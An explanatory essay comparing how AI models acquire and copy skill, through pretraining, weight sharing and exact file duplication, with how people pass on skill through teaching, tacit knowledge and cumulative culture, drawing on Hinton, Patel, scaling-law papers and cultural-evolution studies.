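# Copying, merging and distilling AI skill compared with human teaching and culture

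## The argument that shared learning makes up for slow learning

A person learns to speak or to drive from a modest amount of data, but nobody can copy the skill directly from one brain to another. An artificial neural network needs far more data to reach a comparable level, but its owner can then copy it exactly, and each copy has the whole skill from the start. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that this ease of sharing probably makes digital systems better than people at acquiring knowledge. If he is right, a system can learn slowly from each example and still become very capable, including in dangerous ways.

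A neural network stores its skill in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training begins with its largest stage, pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors. Post-training then makes the model into a useful product through worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner with poor sample efficiency can still become an expert if there is enough data and it can get through it all.

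### Hinton's case for digital learners

Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* begins with the fact that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. This separation requires more energy and precise manufacturing, but it lets exactly the same model run on physically different machines. A learning machine could instead use low-power analog circuits, each with its own quirks, and learn to exploit those quirks. Its knowledge would then work only in that piece of hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this kind of computation, which brains also use, mortal.

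A mortal learner can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to imitate its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. People's outputs are largely sentences. In an interview that Singju Post transcribed, Hinton gave what he admitted was a simplistic account, in which the listener's brain looks for changes to its own connections that would have made it more likely to produce the word it has just heard. The listener therefore learns a good deal from a surprising word but almost nothing from the "chips" in "fish and chips". The listener never receives the speaker's connection strengths, which would be useless anyway because they fit a different brain.

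Identical digital models can also share what they learn through their weights. Thousands of copies can each read different data, compute changes to their weights, and then all adopt the average of those changes. Copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits, according to a podcast remark quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025, Hinton said digital systems are "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information, and gave this as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

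He gave these figures in talks as orders of magnitude and offers no measurements to support them. The trillion bits count what the copies transmit, not what any of them learns from it. The qualitative difference still holds, because the copies share changes to the weights themselves, while a person hears only sentences and must work out from them what to change.

Hinton also makes the stronger claim that chatbots may have a better way than the brain of getting knowledge into connections. What suggested this to him, he told the television journalist Scott Pelley in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reposted, was that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, and still knew far more. A system can hold a lot of knowledge per connection and still learn very little per word it reads, which is the weakness that critics of current AI focus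 on.

### How large the data gap is

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days, that is about 210 million words, though he uses 200 million. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel treats words and tokens as the same thing. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens a word, which would shrink the ratio by about a quarter, a difference that hardly matters on this scale.

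Child-language researchers give similar estimates. *Baby Scale* (2026) compares the 10 million to 100 million words children encounter in early development with the 1 trillion to 10 trillion used to train many modern models. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that children encounter up to a billion words by age 13, which is still 10,000 times fewer than a model trained on 10 trillion words.

Models still learn more slowly than people after pretraining. Patel reports that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example solutions and grading criteria, and that the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

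### Whether the comparison is fair

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap in learning speed between people and AI is only apparent, though the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this in the comments. The essay mainly objects that such comparisons set an experienced person against an untrained network. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

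The essay describes an experiment that shows how much such prior learning helps. Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple platform video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. When the main visual cues were masked together, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. The changes mostly did not affect a learning program that had no prior expectations about such objects, which the researchers tested on a smaller related game. The essay adds that a trained language model can also learn quickly by building on what it already knows, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

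Byrnes accepts that the driving comparison is between unlike things, but thinks a fair version still favours people. He points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one could, somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system might learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at perhaps 60 percent. That estimate is a guess about a system nobody has built, and two years of driving is much more than 30 hours.

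The head start explains less about language, because the count of words begins at birth for the child and at random weights for the model. Defenders of the models can reply that evolution has already done some of the newborn's training. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes (3 billion letters at two bits each come to less than one), while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings and goals for learning, which still happens within a lifetime. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may well explain why people learn so quickly in vision and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He considered it a poor explanation for why people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, since those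 are recent.

A child also takes in information other than words. The essay estimates that the retinas of a 12-year-old have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, roughly 15 times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. Patel puts the whole sensory stream up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a model reads. In the same unit, the two estimates differ by a factor of thousands. The essay counts raw signal from the eye, much of it repetition, and nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of that signal is worth learning from.

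Evidence from blind and deaf people avoids the counting problem. Byrnes recalls, though he says he did not check, that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If abundant sensory data made human learning efficient, losing nearly all of it should do great damage. Patel makes the same argument and extends it to deaf people who sign and read, who he says take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites a study. The point about blindness is stronger, because signing is also language, and a child who grows up among fluent signers may take in about as much of it as a hearing child. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what people see must also count the images in a model's training data, which would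 raise the model's total.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates how much each further hour of language helps children learn words. Frank fitted a model to repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. The fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and their κ values stayed near 1.

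So children get better at learning words as they go, and these models did not, even on similar input. Frank is cautious about the cause, because brains mature during those years, children use the words they know to work out new ones, and parents' reports partly reflect how much a child talks. His models were also small and were trained only on text. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfair counting explains the whole gap.

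### Why larger models would not close the gap

Models may also learn slowly because they are smaller than brains. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so a model as large as a brain might learn from as little data as a brain does.

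A well-known formula allows a check. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted one equation to the results. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, after the model that the team built on the strength of it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The team estimated the constants A, B, α and β from its experiments.

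Because the penalties simply add, a larger model shrinks A/N^α and leaves B/D^β exactly where it was. Patel's calculation begins with a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With that product fixed, the best split between size and data, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives in full, satisfies

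α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size penalty therefore equals β/α times the data penalty. Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at 0.353, also gives 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore a fair but slightly generous rounding. These factors apply to an infinitely large model. A model twenty times larger, which by Patel's count would match the brain,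 would still need about a quarter of the data under the corrected constants, which is a very small saving compared with a gap of 100,000 times or more.

The tenfold limit does depend on the starting point. The compute-optimal amount of data is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately use far more to get small models that are cheap to run. Small size holds these models back, so making them larger could save more data. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a possible saving of about a hundredfold. That is much more than Patel allows, but the model would still need about 500 times as much data as his figure for a human.

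The formula may also be unreliable at the scale of current models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the amount of computation used in the runs it was fitted to. The formula also doesn't cover other ways of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) held the data at 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood, but did not limit computation. It tested repeated passes over the text, stronger safeguards against memorising it, larger models, and groups of models that pool their predictions. The best recipe needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline.

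Patel's conclusion that humans are on a different scaling curve goes slightly beyond what the formula supports. The formula relates model size and data to loss, and the LessWrong essay notes that language models were already better than people at predicting text in 2022, so it isn't clear where a person would fall on the curve. It is still fairly safe to conclude that enlarging current models without changing the training method would leave most of the gap open.

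### One learner, many copies and each use

Hinton and Patel disagree less than they seem to, because they are counting different things. Patel counts the data that one learner needs to reach a skill, and copying doesn't change that amount. If a thousand copies divide 100 trillion tokens among themselves, they still read 100 trillion tokens in total, but each reads less and the work finishes sooner. A person reading 2,000 words an hour would need several million years to read the same data. Pooling what the copies learn therefore removes the limit that a lifespan sets on a slow learner, but it helps little when only a few examples of a skill exist.

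Hinton is interested in what a whole population of copies can know. Each human generation has to learn from scratch, and a million people who want to drive must each take lessons, whereas identical models need the training data only once, however many copies there are. By Patel's ratio, that single training run uses as much text as 100,000 to a million childhoods, which seems excessive compared with one child but less so compared with a country's population. The training text also covers a wider range than any child reads, including law, chemistry and the documentation of every programming language.

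The cost of each use of a skill is a separate issue, because developers can spread the expense of training over billions of sessions. Patel accepts this. He imagines a person who could become a competent programmer only by reading every public repository on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Training that person would make no sense, because they would reach retirement age early in the course and, even after finishing, could work on only one project at a time.

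## How people pass on skill

Nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another, so each learner has to rebuild it. Usually the learner chooses someone to learn from, watches that person or listens to an explanation, then tries the skill and improves through practice and correction. Some of the skill gets lost in the process, but occasionally a learner improves on it. Over many generations, these improvements can produce cumulative culture, the build-up of skills beyond what any one person could invent.

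### Choosing whom to learn from

Infants, children and adults all use signs of success or competence to decide whom to learn from, according to laboratory evidence that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cite in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argue that children in small-scale societies first learn from their parents, and later switch to someone else if they see that person doing better. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

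Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, read the field studies differently. They think parents are the main teachers in such societies, and that whom people learn from afterwards varies a good deal between societies and skills. A young hunter's main model may be a father, an uncle, a sibling or someone unrelated. The disagreement matters because a population benefits from its best practitioners only if other people copy them, and much of the theory below depends on how often this happens.

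### How much speech can carry

Much teaching is spoken, and speech conveys information slowly. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 European and Asian languages. Everyone read versions of the same 15 texts in their own language, about 240,000 syllables in all. The team used separate written material to estimate how many bits of information a syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the same word. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives the information rate.

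Speech conveyed an average of 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5. Languages differed less in this rate than in syllables per second, because people speak more slowly when each syllable carries more information. A syllable carries about 8 bits in Vietnamese and about 4.8 in Basque.

At 39 bits a second, an hour of unbroken speech carries about 140,000 bits, or less than 18 kilobytes. Conveying the trillion bits that Hinton says digital copies can exchange would take some 800 years of non-stop talking. The speech rate leaves out gesture and tone of voice, and it counts predictable words nearly as if they were unpredictable, because the calculation uses only the previous syllable as context. It also doesn't measure how much a listener learns, since a few syllables can be very useful to someone who already knows most of what they need. "The clutch bites late" takes a second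 or two to say and is useful to anyone who can drive, but it means nothing to someone who has never driven.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Teachers cannot say everything they know, so a faster channel would not solve the whole problem. Skill that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle or swim, but not how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. His book *The Tacit Dimension* has the best-known version of the idea, that "we can know more than we can tell".

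Polanyi argued that skill is hard to put into words because people using a skill rely on many details while attending to something else. A cyclist, for example, attends to the road while relying on small movements of the body and handlebars. People can describe what they attend to, but they are often unsure or unaware of what they only rely on. Focusing on one of these details doesn't help much, because the detail then loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

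Scientists also have trouble passing on skill in writing. In 1970, while looking for a thesis topic in the laboratories of the University of Essex, the sociologist Harry Collins came across a group trying to replicate a new type of laser (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021). It was the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported how laboratories had learned to build one. None had managed it from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Advice from a go-between who knew all about the device but had never made one was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success.

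The readers were professional physicists in the same field as the writers, so the problem is hard to attribute to them. It is less clear how much of the missing knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense. Authors also leave out details that could in principle be written down, either to protect a lead over their rivals or because they haven't noticed that the details matter. The study doesn't cleanly separate these causes, but their effect on the laboratory trying to build the laser was much the same.

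Collins (2001) studied a case similar to the TEA laser, the measurement of the Q of sapphire. Q is higher when a vibrating crystal loses less energy. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' results, and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge of how to do the measurement. Codification, which means putting a skill into writing, drawings or rules, has spread a great deal of skill since printing and technical manuals became common, but in these two cases it was not enough even for specialists.

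### Watching, being taught and teaching the next person

Laboratory experiments can show how much each kind of contact adds. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) studied one of the oldest human skills, striking a lump of flint (the core) with a hammerstone to knock off sharp flakes. This is harder than it looks, because the knapper has to hit the right spot near the edge at a suitable angle.

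The team arranged 184 students in chains, in which each person learned from the one before, took a test, and then taught the next. A trained experimenter taught the first learner in every chain. Each of five conditions had six chains, four of up to five people and two of up to ten. Lessons lasted five minutes, and every learner had flint and a hammerstone to practise with. Students were paid according to their own performance and, in the three teaching conditions, their pupil's as well.

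The conditions built on one another. The results below are the team's estimates for the first learner in a chain.

| What the learner had to go on | Usable flakes made | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes only | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Also watching the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Also a tutor who could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
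| Also gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Also speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Watching alone barely helped. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too quick for an onlooker to see where it lands or at what angle. A tutor who slows down or repositions the learner's hand conveys some of this. Speech conveys more, partly because a phrase such as "platform angle" directs learners to something they would not have thought to look at. Speech also gives pupils a way to explain the task when they teach it.

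The margins of error for speech and gesture overlap on every measure in the table, and the evidence that speech is better is strong only when the team considers its six measures together. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, a later paper on the same question, points out that a trained tutor taught only six to eight learners in each condition.

The benefits of teaching also wore off quickly. By the fifth person in the chain, learners in the spoken condition did about as well as those who had only seen finished flakes. Later teachers said less, and more of what they said was wrong. Advice about the angle and about the ridges that carry the force of the blow soon disappeared, while advice to strike near the edge lasted longer.

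Five minutes is a very short lesson. Real knappers serve apprenticeships of several years, and learning to control precisely how the stone breaks can take decades. Morgan and colleagues expect that practice between lessons would have preserved more of the skill. They also describe an earlier experiment in which novices learned to make two-sided stone tools from either spoken or gestured instruction. Both groups made similar tools, but those taught in words followed the instructor's technique more closely. Spoken instruction gave them a better idea of the goal, but they lacked the skill to carry out the technique well and still needed practice.

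### Written advice that got better

Skill can pass along a chain of people without decaying. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had 80 people play ten unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had only two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player, who read it before starting. The previous message was already in the text box, so players could keep it, cut it or add to it. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next person did.

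The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. Tessler and colleagues then compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. Each chain had eight players with two lives each, for a total of sixteen. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average solo player, in roughly the same number of lives.

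That is impressive for a message whose typical length grew from two sentences to six. It also shows the limits of the method, because a chain of eight people did no better than a single player who kept going. The comparison calls for caution, though, because the solo players came from an earlier study and restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new player in a chain began at level one.

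Differences in task and medium may help explain why these chains improved while the toolmakers' chains collapsed. Much of what a player needs to know is facts about the game, such as which blocks kill you and what the key opens, and a sentence can state those fully to anyone who has played games before. Knapping depends far more on manual skill. A spoken lesson also lasts only if the pupil remembers it, whereas a written message is still there after a bad player has had a turn. In some chains, a player failed the first level directly after another had beaten the whole game, and the next player often completed the game anyway, with help from the surviving message. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the editable text is a kind of ratchet, and that they can't say whether chains would have improved without it.

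### Henrich's model of skill in a population

Outside the laboratory people don't learn in single file, and a learner can often choose among many possible teachers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model of what that choice is worth. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, supposes that in each generation N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most do worse than the person they copy, each by a different amount, and a few do better by luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

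Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

z̄ is the average skill, in whatever units suit the task, and Δz̄ is the change in it. α is the shortfall of the most typical copy, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. β is the spread of results around that typical copy, which is large when learners make very different guesses about what they have seen. N is the number of people learning from a common pool, ln N is its natural logarithm, and ε is a constant, about 0.577.

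The formula follows from the curve Henrich chose to describe the learners' results, called a Gumbel distribution. With that curve, the best of N learners can expect to finish β(ε + ln N) above the typical one. The typical learner is α below the old master, so the new master stands at −α + β(ε + ln N) relative to the old. If that is positive, the next generation has somebody better to copy, and average skill rises at the same rate. The break-even number of learners is

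N* = e^(α/β − ε)

For a hard skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the Gumbel curve implies that only about one learner in 3,000 ends up better than the person they copied. Average skill rises by 0.87 a generation in a population of 4,000 learners, which will usually contain such a person, but falls by 0.74 in a population of 800, which usually won't. The break-even point is about 1,670 learners. For an easier skill, with α = 5, it is only about 83, so the smaller population would still improve at that skill, though more slowly than the larger one. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while getting better at its simple ones. These values of α and β are only illustrative, and in 2004 Henrich hoped that experiments would one day estimate them for real tools.

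Morgan's chains correspond roughly to N = 1, because each learner had only one teacher. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so skill falls whenever α is more than about 0.58 times β. Tessler's players also had only one source each, but they could add what they found out for themselves. Henrich allows that in a simple enough task, people can gain more from learning on their own than they lose in copying.

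### The disputed case of Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich writes that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net. He estimated that a typical Tasmanian skill had about 800 learners in a population of 4,000.

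Excavations suggest that some of the difference was due to loss. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that simple skills survive and can even improve.

Some archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them in a harsh maritime climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which has a similar climate and is further from the equator. People there fished with lines, spears and nets, sewed clothes from skins and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in contact with bigger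 groups to the north.

Vaesen and colleagues reject the explanation. Bone points, they say, are the only type of artifact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined and processed ochre, and built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. They argue that if population size were the cause, the harder skills should have gone first. Henrich, however, describes the boats as crude rafts that women often towed by swimming alongside. The evidence that the Tasmanians once caught fish is also in doubt. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but adds that this would not explain why fish bones disappear from the record while seal bones continue.

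The critics also object to the model because real learners don't all find and copy the single best practitioner. In simulations where everybody copies a parent, or whatever is most common, there is no link between population size and skill. Henrich and colleagues reply that the 2004 paper had already covered copying from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the break-even population the same unless p is zero.

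That reply is fair but incomplete. The formula also implies that skill doesn't change when p is zero, which assumes that children copy their parents with no net loss. If copying parents loses skill too, as it presumably does, a population that relies heavily on parents needs more learners to break even than the original formula predicts.

Comparisons between societies don't settle whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Larger populations had more complex tools in two of the studies, and the other six showed no such link. Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information, and neighbouring groups may share a lot. They also cite laboratory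 experiments as support, but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

Tasmania is weak support for the model, because the one loss that both sides accept is of something that seems easy to make. The model's arithmetic is sounder, since a skill that loses something in every copy will fade unless enough learners do better than their teachers and others then copy them. It is still an open question whether the number of learners ever determined if a real society kept or lost its tools.

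### What imperfect copying adds

In Henrich's formula, α lowers skill and β raises it, and both come from imperfect copying. If every learner reproduced the master exactly, both would be zero, and skill would not change unless something other than copying improved it. Most variation among human learners comes from mistakes, and it becomes useful only because other people can spot the rare good result and copy it next.

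Learners can also copy several people at once. Henrich and colleagues describe a model in which a young hunter picks the three best hunters in the community and does what most of them do. He is unlikely to adopt one man's bad habit, because the other two probably don't share it. Copying the majority removes errors that he could never have found by studying one teacher.

The video game messages show people doing this kind of editing in words. About 80 percent of the changes Tessler and colleagues counted were additions and 20 percent were deletions. The players who did best in a game changed the message most, while players who struggled tended to leave it as it was. Good players also wrote more about how the game worked and what to do in it, and less about their own confusion. Concrete advice of this sort was associated with better results for the next reader. Over the generations, players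 added fewer statements of basic rules and more general strategy, such as not getting trapped.

This only works if some people keep discovering new things. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, note that when invention takes a lot of effort, people who imitate can do better than those who invent. As more people imitate, fewer new ideas appear, and imitation becomes less useful. Tessler's players did not face this problem because each had to play two lives of the game before writing anything, and so had new experience to add.

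## Exact copies and lost expertise

Copying a trained AI model introduces none of the errors that people make when they pass on a skill, because the model is a set of files and computers reproduce files exactly. The copy keeps even the skills that nobody can explain. Human organisations cannot copy their members' skills this way, and companies, governments and small societies have lost valuable skills when the people who held them left or died.

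### What has to be copied

The weights file holds long arrays of numbers, with each array labelled by its place in the network. Running the model requires three other things. A short configuration file records the network's shape, such as its number of layers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. It has to be the tokenizer used in training, because a different numbering would turn the model's input into nonsense. A program does the arithmetic that turns a string of tokens into a prediction of the next one.

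A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, so storing an extra copy costs very little. Running each extra copy at a useful speed requires expensive hardware, because its owner has to load the weights into the fast memory of specialised chips. At 192 gigabytes a chip, the weights alone need eleven chips.

The recipient can check the copy by comparing its hash with the original's, which nobody can do with an apprentice and a master. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from the whole file, and it will almost certainly be different if even one bit has changed.

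A chatbot or an AI agent also has parts that are not in its weights. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The developer often connects the model to tools as well, such as a search engine. These parts are text and software, so the developer can copy them exactly too. A thief who took only the weights would get the underlying skill but would have to replace the prompt and tools.

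### Why identical copies can behave differently

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies can therefore answer the same question differently, as can one copy asked twice. The operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answers may still vary.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured that variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

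The variation came from rounding. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depended on how many requests arrived at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. When the team rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

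Faults in the surrounding software can do more damage. The AI company Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on several makers' chips, reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that a misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips had made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Changing a prompt can also alter behaviour a great deal. In May 2025 xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, after it kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

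Operators also alter the weights on purpose. Many round them to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which produces a slightly different model that may be less accurate. Users therefore don't always get an exact copy, although making one is always possible.

### How much a transfer carries

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A network link running at 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, can transfer it in 160 seconds. Coupé and colleagues measured speech at 39 bits a second, a rate at which the same number of bits would take about 13,000 years.

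This comparison greatly overstates the difference, because a weight stores far fewer bits of information than it takes up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. The models could store about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left the capacity at about 2 bits per weight.

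*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random strings instead. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them well must have memorised them. Across hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the limit on memorisation was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 doubled the file size but raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

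If these figures also hold for much larger models, a trillion weights contain 2 trillion to 3.6 trillion bits of information, which would take roughly 1,600 to 2,900 years to convey by speech. The difference is still enormous, but four to eight times smaller than the file size suggests.

The corrected figure comes from experiments that measured memorised facts and strings, and nobody has a comparable unit for skills such as driving or writing a proof. The figure also covers everything the model knows, while a learner driver doesn't need the instructor's knowledge of cooking. A better comparison would count only what the recipient lacks, which can be very little. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and another group of colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to 91 percent accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. Those numbers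 take up 26 bytes, about as much information as five seconds of speech. The model had already learned nearly all the mathematics it needed.

Unlike a teacher, someone copying a file doesn't need to know what matters, because the copy includes everything, useful or not. This is why, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies duplicating their best AI engineers with their tacit knowledge intact. He thinks his overall picture of future firms has a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

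### A skill that died with its holders

A small society can lose a skill very quickly. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the oldest and most knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (fishing spears). They also stopped building the long entrance passages that kept their snow houses warm.

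Without these tools they had trouble hunting caribou and catching fish, and the population shrank. In about 1862 they met Inuit from around Baffin Island, who still had the missing skills, and relearned them. The kayaks they then built followed the visitors' design.

Henrich's model describes a decline over generations, but here the loss took only as long as the epidemic. The survivors knew that kayaks were possible and had good reason to want them, but didn't reinvent them in about forty years. The cause and date are less certain than the loss, because the story of the epidemic comes from oral tradition that visitors wrote down generations later.

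### Forgetting on an aircraft production line

A company can lose skill while it is still using it. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard used Lockheed's records of the hours that workers spent on each of the 250 L-1011 passenger jets it built between 1970 and 1984. At first the hours fell, as they usually do in aircraft factories. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours rose again.

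The usual formula for learning on the job can't produce such a rise. It is

L = A · E^θ

L is the labour hours needed to build a plane, A is a constant and E is experience, which the traditional version measures as the number of planes built so far. θ is negative, so hours fall as experience grows. The number of planes built can only go up, so the formula predicts that hours will keep falling.

Benkard instead let experience wear away each month:

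E_t = δ · E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

E_t is the experience available in month t, q is the number of planes finished in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nobody forgets anything and the formula is the traditional one. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, which means that 61 percent of experience is left after twelve months and half is left after about 17 months.

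A factory therefore can't keep accumulating experience indefinitely. At a steady monthly output q, experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), which is 25 times the monthly output when δ is 0.96. Lockheed's output varied from 42 planes a year to four. Its experience would have levelled off at the equivalent of about 88 planes if it had kept up the faster rate, and about eight at the slower rate. Benkard estimated that doubling experience cuts labour hours by 35 to 40 percent, so a factory at the slower rate would eventually need more than four times as many hours per plane as one at the faster rate.

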